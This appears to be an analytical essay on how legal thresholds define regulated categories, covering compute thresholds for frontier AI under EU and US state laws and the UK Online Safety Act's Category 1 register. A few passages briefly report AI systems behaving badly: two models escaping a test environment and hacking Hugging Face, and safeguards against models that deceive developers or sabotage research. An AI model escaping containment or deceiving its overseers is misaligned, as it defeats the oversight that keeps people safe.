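Another reply is that the strongest models still tend to come from the largest training runs. The company with the most chips can usually use the same better methods as its smaller rivals, and it can stay ahead by applying them at a larger scale. Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining gained more from reinforcement learning, both in chess and in a test with mathematical text, which suggests that the two kinds of training work best together. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief, as saying that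 pretraining "isn't dead" and is waiting for returns from reasoning to slow down.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect large runs to matter in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In experiments with small models, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that the innovations they didn't test added less than another tenfold. Much of the remaining gain came from methods that help more as runs get larger. Ho reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. A developer working well below a legal threshold may therefore gain less from a new idea than one working above it.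 However, the largest of these experiments used only about 10^18 operations. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

Even if the largest training runs do produce the strongest models, the reply fits the EU's relative standard better than it fits the American laws. Those laws measure catastrophic risk in absolute terms, regardless of whether a model has fallen behind the leaders.

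The remaining defence is that lawmakers meant compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Ansari accepts this and describes compute thresholds as necessary but not sufficient. A filter spares regulators the expense of testing every model for dangerous abilities, but it needs a second stage and a way to include models it misses. The EU's law has both, because developers can rebut a model's classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Under the state laws, a model at or below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model however capable it is, and no official can designate it as one.

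### How one line can be too wide and too narrow

Coverage can shrink in this sense even as the number of covered models grows. For example, one developer might train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and run it with ordinary amounts of inference, while another trains a reasoning model with 5 × 10^25 operations that customers run with 100 times the usual inference. On Ord's rule, the second model would perform like one pretrained with about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, roughly ten times as many as the first. American law would cover only the first model, even though the second is stronger.

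Both errors grow as strong models need less compute, which brings them below the threshold, and as cheaper chips let ordinary developers exceed it. The crowded pretraining frontier Caputo describes would have the same result, because many companies would be at a similar level and the compute count would leave out the important differences between them.

Moving the American threshold cannot correct both errors. Raising it to 10^27 would exclude the first model but still miss the second. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover the second, but also most of the models on Epoch's list that now fall only under the EU's presumption.

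## The view that companies will arrange to fall outside the definitions

The remaining prediction, unlike that of passive drift, depends on what companies intend. A developer measures its own training compute, decides where one model ends and the next begins, and names its releases. People who hold this view expect that if regulation is burdensome, the developer will choose the measurement, boundary or name that keeps it out of the regulated category.

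*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) expects loose counting rules to produce "creative compliance", in which a company follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a developer can sometimes lower its compute figure without lowering the risk. The institute still regards compute as the most reliable of the simple measures, partly because it is hard to manipulate.

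A company is more tempted to arrange to fall outside a definition when it is close to the threshold. A developer whose training run took 1.2 × 10^26 operations might be able to get its count under 10^26, depending on what the rules let it leave out, but a developer whose run took 5 × 10^26 can't do so by rounding.

### Which computation counts

A developer can estimate training compute from its chips and their running time or, for some language models, by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens in the training data. By the second method, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Neither method specifies how to count abandoned runs or data that other models produced.

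The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts under the AI Act. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

Casper and colleagues had already proposed seven principles for any such law. A developer should count everything a project spends, but may leave out open resources it got free from others and work done only to reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates, but it must file an itemised report that an auditor can check. Legislators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and regularly update both the thresholds and the counting rules.

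| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Counts | Counts |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Need not count | Counts |
| Training models that grade answers | Need not count | Counts |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Counts |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | Counts if part of the project; general research is a grey area |
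| Training that went into reused open weights | Counts | Exempt, unless the same developer released them recently |
| Safety testing | Need not count if purely diagnostic | Exempt if the developer can justify it to an auditor |

Several of the Commission's exceptions resemble advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Casper and colleagues had criticised that advice for creating loopholes. The exception for experiments could matter a great deal, since experiments and other unreleased work use most of companies' research compute. But it also has a practical justification, because one experiment may inform five later models and there is no obvious formula for dividing its compute among them.

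The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, which helps only companies near the threshold. For example, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

Separate thresholds for cost and compute would make it harder for developers to fall outside the definition by changing how they train a model. Human-written data costs a lot of money but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer close to a compute threshold could stay under it by buying more human-written data. Under the principles, crossing either threshold would be enough to fall within the definition, whereas the final text of California's SB 1047 required crossing both.

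### Whether a distilled model inherits its parent's status

Distillation can reduce a model's counted compute far more than rounding can. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data from it, and uses 4 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on that data. Under the European Commission's list, the smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. If the larger model's training also counts, the total is about 34 times as high, at 2.06 × 10^26, which is above both the European and American thresholds.

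Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under 6 million dollars. They object that this figure leaves out the cost of the model that taught V3, which they identify as DeepSeek-R1. The published R1 was built on V3, so the teacher was presumably an earlier version. Nobody outside the company can say how much the figure omits.

The position is less clear when one company makes both models. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as development of the same model, and it mentions distillation as a technique that blurs the boundary. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) concluded that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger originals met the test. One way to reconcile this with the exemption is to count the larger model's compute if the smaller model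 inherits its weights, but start a new count if the smaller model uses only its outputs and has a large pretraining run of its own. A court might read the text differently.

The American state definitions mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not distillation, and New York deleted a clause that would have covered some distilled models. Legislators could remove the ambiguity by giving every distilled model the same status as its parent. That rule would also cover models small enough to run on a phone and much weaker than their parents, so legislators would want to add a minimum size or a capability test. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models already works as a capability test, but the Commission would have to notice a distilled model before applying it.

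### When a modified model is a new one

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification changes the model significantly. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

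If a model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a company that modifies it using another 1.5 × 10^25 does not become a provider, but one that uses 2.5 × 10^25 does. Because the original was in the systemic-risk class, the second company's modified model is presumed to be in it too. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model in that class falls to a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, so a company cannot get a higher limit by not knowing the figure.

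The one-third test allows larger modifications as the original model grows. Starting from a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, a company could add 1.9 × 10^26 without becoming the provider of the modified model, although that is nearly twice California's threshold for a frontier model. Two unrelated companies could also each add 30 per cent in turn without either becoming the provider. The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it expects to revisit the rule. SB 1047 instead used a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations together with a cost above 10 million dollars. A law could apply whichever limit is lower.

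The three state laws set no figure for how much modification is enough. Read literally, their definitions count the compute used for any fine-tuning together with that of the original training run, so a small company that adjusts a frontier model would have a frontier model too. The revenue test would still exempt it from the heaviest duties.

A developer might also divide the work among several companies. The state laws partly address this by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer. A company could also publish a half-trained model and then download it as a free resource. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues would count anything the same developer had released in roughly the previous six months.

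### Models used only inside the company

A company can also keep its strongest model for its own staff. Under the state laws, that model is still a frontier model, but some duties depend on its release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that California and New York tie public transparency reports to "deployment", meaning that a third party gets access. Large developers must still assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. They must also review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word, which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results.

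The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. The European Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, namely use in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a public chatbot probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that only designs experiments for the next model does. Kwon and Casper think another route would cover most internal models, since a company usually connects a model to tools and data and so builds it into a system that it puts into service for its own use. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption.

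A regulator may still learn little about a company that falls within the definitions. The EU's code of practice requires detailed reports on a model's abilities, but they are due only when the company places the model on the market. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but they would have to know which company to ask.

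Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what the system does, such as whether it does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would have to take the company's word for much of this. A limit on the total compute used to run the model would be easier to check, but it would track risk less closely.

This gap can combine with the one for distillation. A company could keep a very large model internal, use it to produce training data, and sell only a small model trained on that data. Under the Commission's rules, the small model's compute count would exclude the compute used to train the large one, and it isn't settled whether generating the data would count as putting the large model on the market. The law lets companies try this arrangement, but that doesn't show that any company has adopted it to avoid a duty.

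### What companies have done

The best-known dispute over the word "frontier" came before any of these laws imposed duties. In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without the safety report that had accompanied its earlier fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI reportedly said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's launch post presented the model as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o and said graders preferred the websites it made 80 per cent of the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* gives a 21.4-point gain on a test of software tasks.

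A model can beat its predecessor without being among the strongest available, so OpenAI's explanation was not absurd. But OpenAI decided both what the label meant and what followed from it. SplxAI, a company that tests models for weaknesses, found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to allow deliberate misuse.

What a developer calls a release matters less under the current laws. A preview that the public can use online counts as deployed under the state laws because it is available to third parties. The EU's test is also whether the model has become available, with or without payment. Nor can a developer remove a model from the EU's systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk and keeps the model in the class.

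A closer test of the prediction came in February 2026. California holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, so the thresholds a company writes for itself have legal force. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

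OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous and that it had only proxy measures of such autonomy, not a definitive test. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the documents ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

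This is the strongest documented case for the prediction, since a company interpreted its own threshold in the way that required less of it. But it fits the prediction imperfectly, because OpenAI had put the model in the "high" class itself, without what it called "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also published its reading of the framework alongside the model.

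Companies have kept strong models internal, but for stated reasons other than avoiding a regulatory definition. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff make heavy use of an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. It also described this model in a public risk report, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide it. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. The sources said the motive was fear that nobody could control the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

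None of these companies is known to have trimmed a training run or chosen a counting method to stay below a legal threshold, but that is weak evidence that none has. Outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two, so a cluster of models just under 10^25 would be hard to detect. Developers must report their figures to the Commission only if they are above the EU threshold, so those that count themselves below it send no notice. The laws are also new, and the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026.

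### Why a company might stay inside

Staying under a compute threshold means giving up some capability, unless a developer can rely on distillation or a favourable count. A company that planned to use 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut its run by four-fifths to fall outside California's category, while its rivals would not. The obligations it avoided would be modest. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

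A developer can avoid the EU's heavier duties by clearly excluding its model from the EU market, but it would then lose its European customers. If a customer put the model into a product there anyway, the European Commission would treat the customer as the provider. Businesses that build on a model also need its documentation to meet their own obligations, so they have a reason to prefer a supplier that accepts its duties.

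Reputation sometimes pushes companies towards the stricter category. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its "critical" threshold, and it planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to reassure both investors and governments at the time. A high rating also has some benefit for the company, because it advertises a powerful product.

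A company can draw official scrutiny over a model it has not released. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Several states wrote to the company within weeks, and in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general promised "decisive action" to protect their citizens.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, which would narrow the gap for internal models. OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could form a "moat" around established companies if the rules came to cover smaller ones, though he thought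 the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned in a 2025 letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

That difference in cost suggests that avoidance is more likely among companies near a threshold than among the largest developers. The disputes that reach the press involve the largest developers, but they are well above the revenue threshold and have the least to gain from contesting whether they are covered. A company approaching 10^25 operations for the first time, with a small legal staff and no public profile, has more reason to count its operations carefully to stay below the threshold.

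## Who can redraw the line: the top tier of Britain's Online Safety Act

Each of the three predictions depends on who can change a legal category and what stops them. A fixed threshold widens a category only while the people in charge of it leave it alone. Lobbying narrows a category only if someone with the power to change it agrees to, and companies can arrange to fall outside it only if the drafters left them room. Britain's Category 1 is a good case to examine because a lawsuit made the government's internal advice public.

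Such papers usually stay private. A campaigner asked Ofcom about its meetings with Meta, X, Google and TikTok on another part of the Act. Ofcom refused to release even the dates, agendas and names of those attending, and the First-tier Tribunal upheld that refusal in *David Babbs v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). The court record on Category 1 therefore shows what officials told ministers, but little of what the largest platforms told Ofcom.

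Parliament delegated the power to set the Category 1 thresholds to the Secretary of State, who sets them in regulations under Schedule 11 of the Online Safety Act. The High Court describes the procedure in *Wikimedia v Secretary of State* (2025). Ofcom had six months to carry out research and then had to advise the Secretary of State, who had to consider the advice and put draft regulations before both Houses of Parliament for approval. Ofcom then had to register every service that met the conditions. The courts can review the lawfulness of each decision.

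The purpose of Category 1 also shaped where the line was drawn. Its duties replaced the bill's original provisions on content that is "legal but harmful" to adults. Providers must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users, protect journalism and political debate, enforce their own terms of service consistently, and publish a yearly transparency report. These duties make most sense for services that influence public debate, which are not always the most dangerous ones.

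### Where the numbers came from

When setting the thresholds, the Secretary of State had to consider how a service's user numbers and functionalities (features through which users interact) affect how "easily, quickly and widely" users' posts spread. Mr Justice Johnson, the judge in the Wikimedia case, shortened this to "viral dissemination".

Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024), its advice to the Secretary of State, found little research on what makes content spread and no agreement on which factors matter most. Ofcom therefore built its own dataset of 101 services that it thought the Act covered, each reaching at least 5 per cent of British internet users aged 15 and over in October 2023. Staff checked every service for 22 features, then replaced the services' names with general labels such as "social media" so that nobody designing the thresholds could target particular companies. They looked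 at a named list only at the end.

Of the 101 services, 44 had a content recommender system and 31 let users forward or reshare posts to others on the same service. Ofcom judged that these two features did the most to spread content, because both bring posts to new audiences. Livestreaming also spreads content quickly, but few services in the sample offered it.

The user numbers had less evidence behind them. Ofcom found no research showing a particular size at which content starts to spread much more widely, so it assumed that spread generally increases with user numbers. It set the higher threshold at 34 million users, about half the population, reasoning that above this size a recommender alone can reach a very large audience. Between 7 million users, about a tenth of the population, and 34 million, it required both a recommender and a resharing feature. It estimated that 12 to 16 services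 would qualify, and cited that number as a sign that the thresholds struck the right balance.

The figures therefore reflect both evidence about how content spreads and a judgement about how long the list should be. The evidence would have supported 6 million or 10 million about as well as 7 million.

### What officials told ministers

Ofcom sent its advice on 29 February 2024, and over the next year civil servants wrote 14 submissions to ministers about the regulations. According to the High Court, the Conservative Secretary of State at the time objected that "the likes of Amazon" would probably be in Category 1 while Pornhub would not, and that the advice left out small but risky services. Officials replied that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and the protection of children, and that Category 1 was for services with a significant influence over public discourse.

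Officials also offered her a way to narrow the category. Ofcom could investigate how recommenders work on different kinds of service, and the regulations could then exclude some of those services. Ofcom's policy directors told officials that very little information existed and that robust rules distinguishing types of service would be extremely difficult to write. Three days after making the offer, officials advised her not to pursue it because the extra work would delay the regulations.

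In April 2024 the Mid Size Platform Group wrote to her. Its seven members included the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia. The group argued that Ofcom's definition of a recommender would cover almost any platform that organised content. It wanted exemptions for systems that have a safety purpose, only reflect a customer's past purchases, or are a minor part of the service.

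During the general election campaign that followed, officials considered five options for leaving Wikipedia out. They could exclude charities, exclude services without paid advertising, count only recommenders "integral" to a service, count only users who interact with the recommender, or ask Ofcom for more research. They concluded that any change without further research might exclude services that belonged in the category, because outsiders cannot see how most recommenders work and companies keep changing them.

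The word "integral" would have been hard to apply. A social network that offered a chronological feed alongside its recommended one could have argued that the recommender was an optional extra. Officials would then have had to decide how many people must use a recommender, and for how long, before it counts as integral, and they had no data to base that decision on.

After Labour took office in July 2024, its minister Baroness Jones of Whitchurch worried about "outliers" such as Google Maps, Google Photos, Amazon and eBay, though apparently less about Wikipedia. Officials prepared more options for excluding such services, then advised against every option because of the risk of loopholes. They also had a policy reason for keeping online encyclopaedias in the top tier: Wikipedia holds journalism and content of democratic importance.

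Ofcom had said it lacked the legal power to do more research until the first regulations were in force. Ministers therefore had to draw the line before Ofcom could investigate where it would fall. On 31 July the minister replied that she "reluctantly" agreed, because the Act left ministers little discretion. The Secretary of State accepted Ofcom's thresholds in September.

Her explanation is only partly convincing. Schedule 11 let the Secretary of State add any characteristic of a service that he considered relevant, so the law did not rule out a narrower definition. Ministers lacked the evidence to justify one and were unwilling to accept the delay. They also knew they could amend the regulations later.

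Ministers of both parties and a group of medium-sized platforms had all wanted a different list, but none of them got the thresholds changed. The one notable change to the definition of recommenders was that the final regulations left out a second sentence Ofcom had recommended, which said that services typically rely on recommenders "to facilitate user engagement with content". That sentence would have helped Wikipedia argue that its own tools were not recommenders.

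### Wikipedia goes to court

The regulations came into force on 27 February 2025. Wikimedia and BLN, an anonymous volunteer who had made almost 140,000 edits, challenged them. About 26 million people in Britain use Wikipedia each month. They typically read only what they look for, and volunteers remove most bad edits quickly. In 2024 Wikimedia received 664 takedown requests across all its projects and had to comply with four. TikTok received 375,899 reports of illegal content and removed 63,723 items.

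Wikimedia most feared the duty to let users filter out people who have not verified their identity. Wikipedia articles are joint work. For example, 11 people wrote the first sentence of the one on Queen Elizabeth II. An article without its unverified contributions would often make no sense. BLN also described threats against Wikipedia's administrators, who would have to choose between giving up their anonymity and giving up some of their work.

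Under the regulations, a recommender is any system that uses algorithms to affect how users may encounter other users' content. Whether Wikipedia has one depends on features that most readers never see, such as the New Pages Feed, which helps volunteers check new articles. The feed uses algorithms to list the pages, predict their quality and tag those with problems such as missing sources. Read literally, the definition could cover the feed, although the feed's purpose is to stop poor content from spreading.

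Wikimedia described two ways to keep Wikipedia out of the category. With 26 million users, Wikipedia is below the 34 million threshold, so it can qualify only under the 7 million test, which requires both a recommender and a sharing function. To get below 7 million, Wikimedia would have to turn away about 73 per cent of Wikipedia's British users, for instance by blocking access once it reached a monthly limit. It could instead switch off important features. Removing either the recommender or the sharing function would be enough, provided Wikimedia could work out which of its many tools the definitions covered.

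Both would be reclassification, but not the kind people usually fear when they predict that companies will avoid regulation. Wikimedia described them in open court as harms it hoped to avoid, and neither would have made Wikipedia safer.

The claim failed on all four grounds. Wikimedia and BLN argued that the Secretary of State had not properly considered how features affect viral dissemination, because he had assumed that recommenders are always central to a service. Johnson held that the duty was general, covered a vast number of services, and did not oblige a minister to work through every way a feature might operate. The Secretary of State had also known that the advice was general and might produce outliers.

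They also called the regulation irrational, which in law means so seriously flawed that it lacks a sound logical basis. Johnson thought there was a "perfectly cogent" argument that it would be irrational to find that Wikipedia's features make content go viral. But the Secretary of State had made no such finding. He had chosen imperfect criteria for a whole industry, and nobody had produced a worked-out alternative that was better.

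Wikimedia had suggested taking account of the time people spend on a service. They spend about 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia, compared with 32 hours on the sites of Meta and Google's parent company. The judge saw no clear evidence that time spent determines how widely content spreads. Officials had considered a similar idea and concluded it would be very difficult to measure.

Johnson did accept Wikimedia's argument that rules with sharp cut-offs usually belong in systems that handle very many cases, such as welfare benefits and immigration. Category 1 would probably have fewer than 20 members, so Parliament could have let the regulator judge each service individually. But it chose general conditions, and ministers had to work within that choice.

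The human rights argument failed because only a victim of a breach can bring one. Wikimedia had told Ofcom in May 2025 that Wikipedia was not a Category 1 service, but it told the court that Wikipedia was "likely" to be one. Neither side asked the judge to decide whether it was. Because Wikimedia did not argue outright that the regulation covered Wikipedia, it could not show that it was a victim, and Johnson refused permission for this ground.

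Wikimedia's remaining complaint was that ministers had treated a charity like a highly profitable social media company. It failed both on the same point about victims and on its merits. Johnson found nothing in the Act showing that Parliament was targeting only profit-making companies, and no evidence that being a charity reduced Wikipedia's potential to influence public debate.

Johnson dismissed the case on 11 August 2025, but stressed that the decision was not "a green light" for a regime that would significantly impede Wikipedia. If Ofcom wrongly placed Wikipedia in Category 1, Wikimedia could return to court. If the placement was right but Wikipedia could not keep operating, the Secretary of State might have to amend the regulations or exempt a class of services, which the Act allows where the risk of harm is low.

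He also mentioned readings of the regulation that might keep Wikipedia out of the top tier, such as not counting moderators as "users" while they moderate, or counting only recommenders that serve users generally. These suggestions were useful to Ofcom, which must interpret the regulation compatibly with human rights as far as possible.

Wikimedia announced on 12 September 2025 that it would not appeal, as PPC Land reported in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list*. Wikimedia lost, but its challenge affected every large platform. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that the challenge delayed Ofcom's register, which the industry had expected in summer 2025, and the codes that set out what many of the duties require.

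### The register of July 2026

Ofcom published the register on 10 July 2026, together with the list of emerging Category 1 services that the Act requires.

| Class | Test (average monthly UK users) | Number | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Over 34 million and a recommender; or over 7 million, a recommender and a sharing function | 11 | Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X, YouTube |
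| Category 2A | Over 7 million, for search engines not confined to one topic | 4 | Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT's search function, Facebook's Feed Deep Dive |
| Category 2B | Over 3 million and direct messaging | 24 | Among them Airbnb, Discord, eBay, Mumsnet, Pornhub, Strava and Uber Eats |
| Emerging Category 1 | At least 75 per cent of a Category 1 user threshold, plus any required combination of features | 4 | iMessage, Messenger, Threads, Wikipedia |

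Category 1 has slightly fewer services than the 12 to 16 Ofcom had estimated. The minister's 2024 complaint turned out to be wrong about Amazon, which is in no category. Google Maps and Google Photos, two of Baroness Jones's outliers, are not in any category either. Pornhub is in Category 2B, alongside food delivery and fitness tracking services, because it has enough users and lets them send direct messages.

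Ofcom has not publicly explained those absences. A member of the public asked for correspondence about Google Maps and Amazon, but Ofcom refused on 12 August because the search would take more than the 18 hours of staff time that the law allows for (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom had noted in its 2024 advice that some retail services might be exempt from the Act, which could explain Amazon's absence. The absences may also be temporary, because Ofcom had not finished assessing a limited number of services when it published the register (*FAQs*, 2026).

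Ofcom presents itself as having had little choice. Its *Categorisation Impact Assessment Statement of Reasons*, from shortly before the register, describes the regulator's decisions as "constrained by" the legislation. Where the wording is ambiguous, Ofcom says it looks for the objective meaning and tries to give effect to Parliament's intention.

That left room for a decision in Wikipedia's favour. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), a lawyer for Wikimedia who gave evidence in the case, reports in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act* that Ofcom reached that decision through "a novel reading of the law". Ofcom said in July that it planned to publish its decisions on registered services in the coming months, after agreeing with companies what to keep confidential. The plan did not cover services on the emerging list, such as Wikipedia.

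The emerging list gives a clue to Ofcom's reasoning. The 75 per cent rule produces user thresholds of 25.5 million and 5.25 million. Threads is listed under the lower threshold because it has both a recommender and a sharing function but not yet 7 million users. Wikipedia is listed under the higher threshold, for which Ofcom looks only at user numbers. Since Wikipedia must therefore have more than 7 million users, Ofcom must have decided that it lacks a recommender, a sharing function or both, as the regulations define them.

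If Wikipedia lacks only the sharing function, it would enter Category 1 by growing from 26 million users to more than 34 million, a rise of about 31 per cent. If it lacks the recommender, no amount of growth would be enough. Wikimedia is asking for a permanent exemption because Ofcom could reassess at any time.

Services on the emerging list have no extra duties. Ofcom normally averages a service's users over at least six months, so a brief surge does not put it in a category. A provider already on the register can ask for removal at any time, based on a change in the regulations or in its service.

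A provider can also appeal to the Upper Tribunal within a month of Ofcom's decision. Littlewood and Miah (2026), in *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, point out that the tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally rather than deciding the matter afresh. Under section 167 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the extra duties are suspended until an appeal against registration ends. They still apply during an appeal against a refusal to remove a service from the register, so a provider that misses the first month must comply while it seeks removal.

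Appeals are also fairly cheap. Pinsent Masons' *Costs rules stand for Online Safety Act appeals* reports that providers who lose will not generally have to pay Ofcom's costs, after a proposal to change the rules was withdrawn. A company could therefore use an appeal to gain time, but no provider is publicly known to have appealed against its place on the register.

The timetable may be the reason. Some duties applied at once, and Category 1 services had to publish summaries of their risk assessments by November 2026. But the most demanding duties, including user verification and the rules on fraudulent advertising, will not take effect until Ofcom issues codes, which it has promised by mid-2027. The one-month appeal period ended before companies knew what those duties would cost, so a company that wants to leave the category is more likely to request removal than to appeal.

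The largest platforms have sued over other matters. On 30 October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X lost a challenge to the amount of information Ofcom was demanding from them, as CNA reported in *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog* (2026).

### Small but risky services

Critics object that the thresholds leave out forums, including some that promote suicide or self-harm, and believe Parliament had already dealt with the problem. The bill originally required a Category 1 service to meet conditions on both size and functionality. In July 2023 Baroness Morgan of Cotes proposed changing "and" to "or", so that functionality alone could be enough (debate republished by Parallel Parliament, 2023). Carnegie UK's *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* supported the change because it would make the law depend more on risk.

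The Lords passed the amendment and the government accepted it. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had warned that without it the law would exclude many small, harmful services while covering low-risk ones such as Wikipedia.

In its advice, Ofcom then "discounted" a test based only on features, reasoning that a small audience limits how fast and widely content spreads. Ministers followed this advice. In February 2025 one of them told a Commons committee that the thresholds were "unlikely to capture" small but risky services, according to Hansard (2025), the official record.

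The Lords debated the regulations on 24 February (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Baroness Jones said that the government had looked for a "workable and robust condition" to cover these services and had not found one. The Secretary of State still had to consider how content spreads, and could not hand the choice of services to Ofcom or coroners. She also feared bringing in hundreds of small, harmless sites.

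Lord Clement-Jones replied that harmful content moves to wherever regulation is lightest, and that the thresholds showed people where to go. He quoted the minister who had accepted the 2023 amendment and told the Lords that a threshold could rest on user numbers, functionalities, or both. Peers then voted 86 to 55 for his motion regretting the regulations, defeating the government (UK Parliament, 2025). The vote had no legal effect, because a motion of this kind cannot stop or amend regulations (UK Parliament, *Question on non-fatal motion to object to the instrument put*).

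Parliament's wording seems to have allowed a route into Category 1 without a user threshold. The regulations had to cover both user numbers and functionalities, but a service only has to meet a condition about one of them. The Secretary of State could have kept the two existing tests and added a third based on functionalities alone.

The duty to take the spread of content into account raises a harder question. Baroness Morgan argued that a minister who must take a factor into account is not bound by it alone. The High Court's later ruling gives her some support, because Mr Justice Johnson held that the Secretary of State had met the duty by considering the matter in general terms. But he also said the Category 1 threshold is intended to capture viral dissemination. A company could have used that remark to challenge a rule that brought in a forum with a few thousand members, though no court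 has decided whether such a challenge would succeed.

Even with the legal power, ministers would have struggled to write the condition. A forum that encourages suicide may have the same features as one for gardeners. They differ in their content and the harm they have done, and somebody would have to assess both. Ofcom's research could not show how many harmless sites a test based on features would bring in, because its dataset left out every service that reached less than 5 per cent of British internet users. The government's figure of hundreds may be right, but nobody could have checked it against the data behind the thresholds.

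It is also unclear how much Category 1 status would achieve against the worst forums. Lord Clement-Jones listed the duties they avoid, including publishing transparency reports, enforcing their terms of service and giving users tools to control what they see. A transparency report might reveal something useful. But requiring a site to enforce its terms does little if those terms permit the harm, and its members are unlikely to turn on a filter. Ofcom can already take enforcement action over illegal content against a service of any size, and it has set up a team for small but risky ones.

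### What would settle the question

Baroness Jones believed that the Act left ministers little choice, while her critics believed ministers had more freedom than they used. The next few years could show who was right, because the obstacle officials cited in 2024 is gone. Now that the first regulations are in force, Ofcom can research how recommenders work on different services and advise on new thresholds. A Secretary of State who rejects that advice must publish the reasons.

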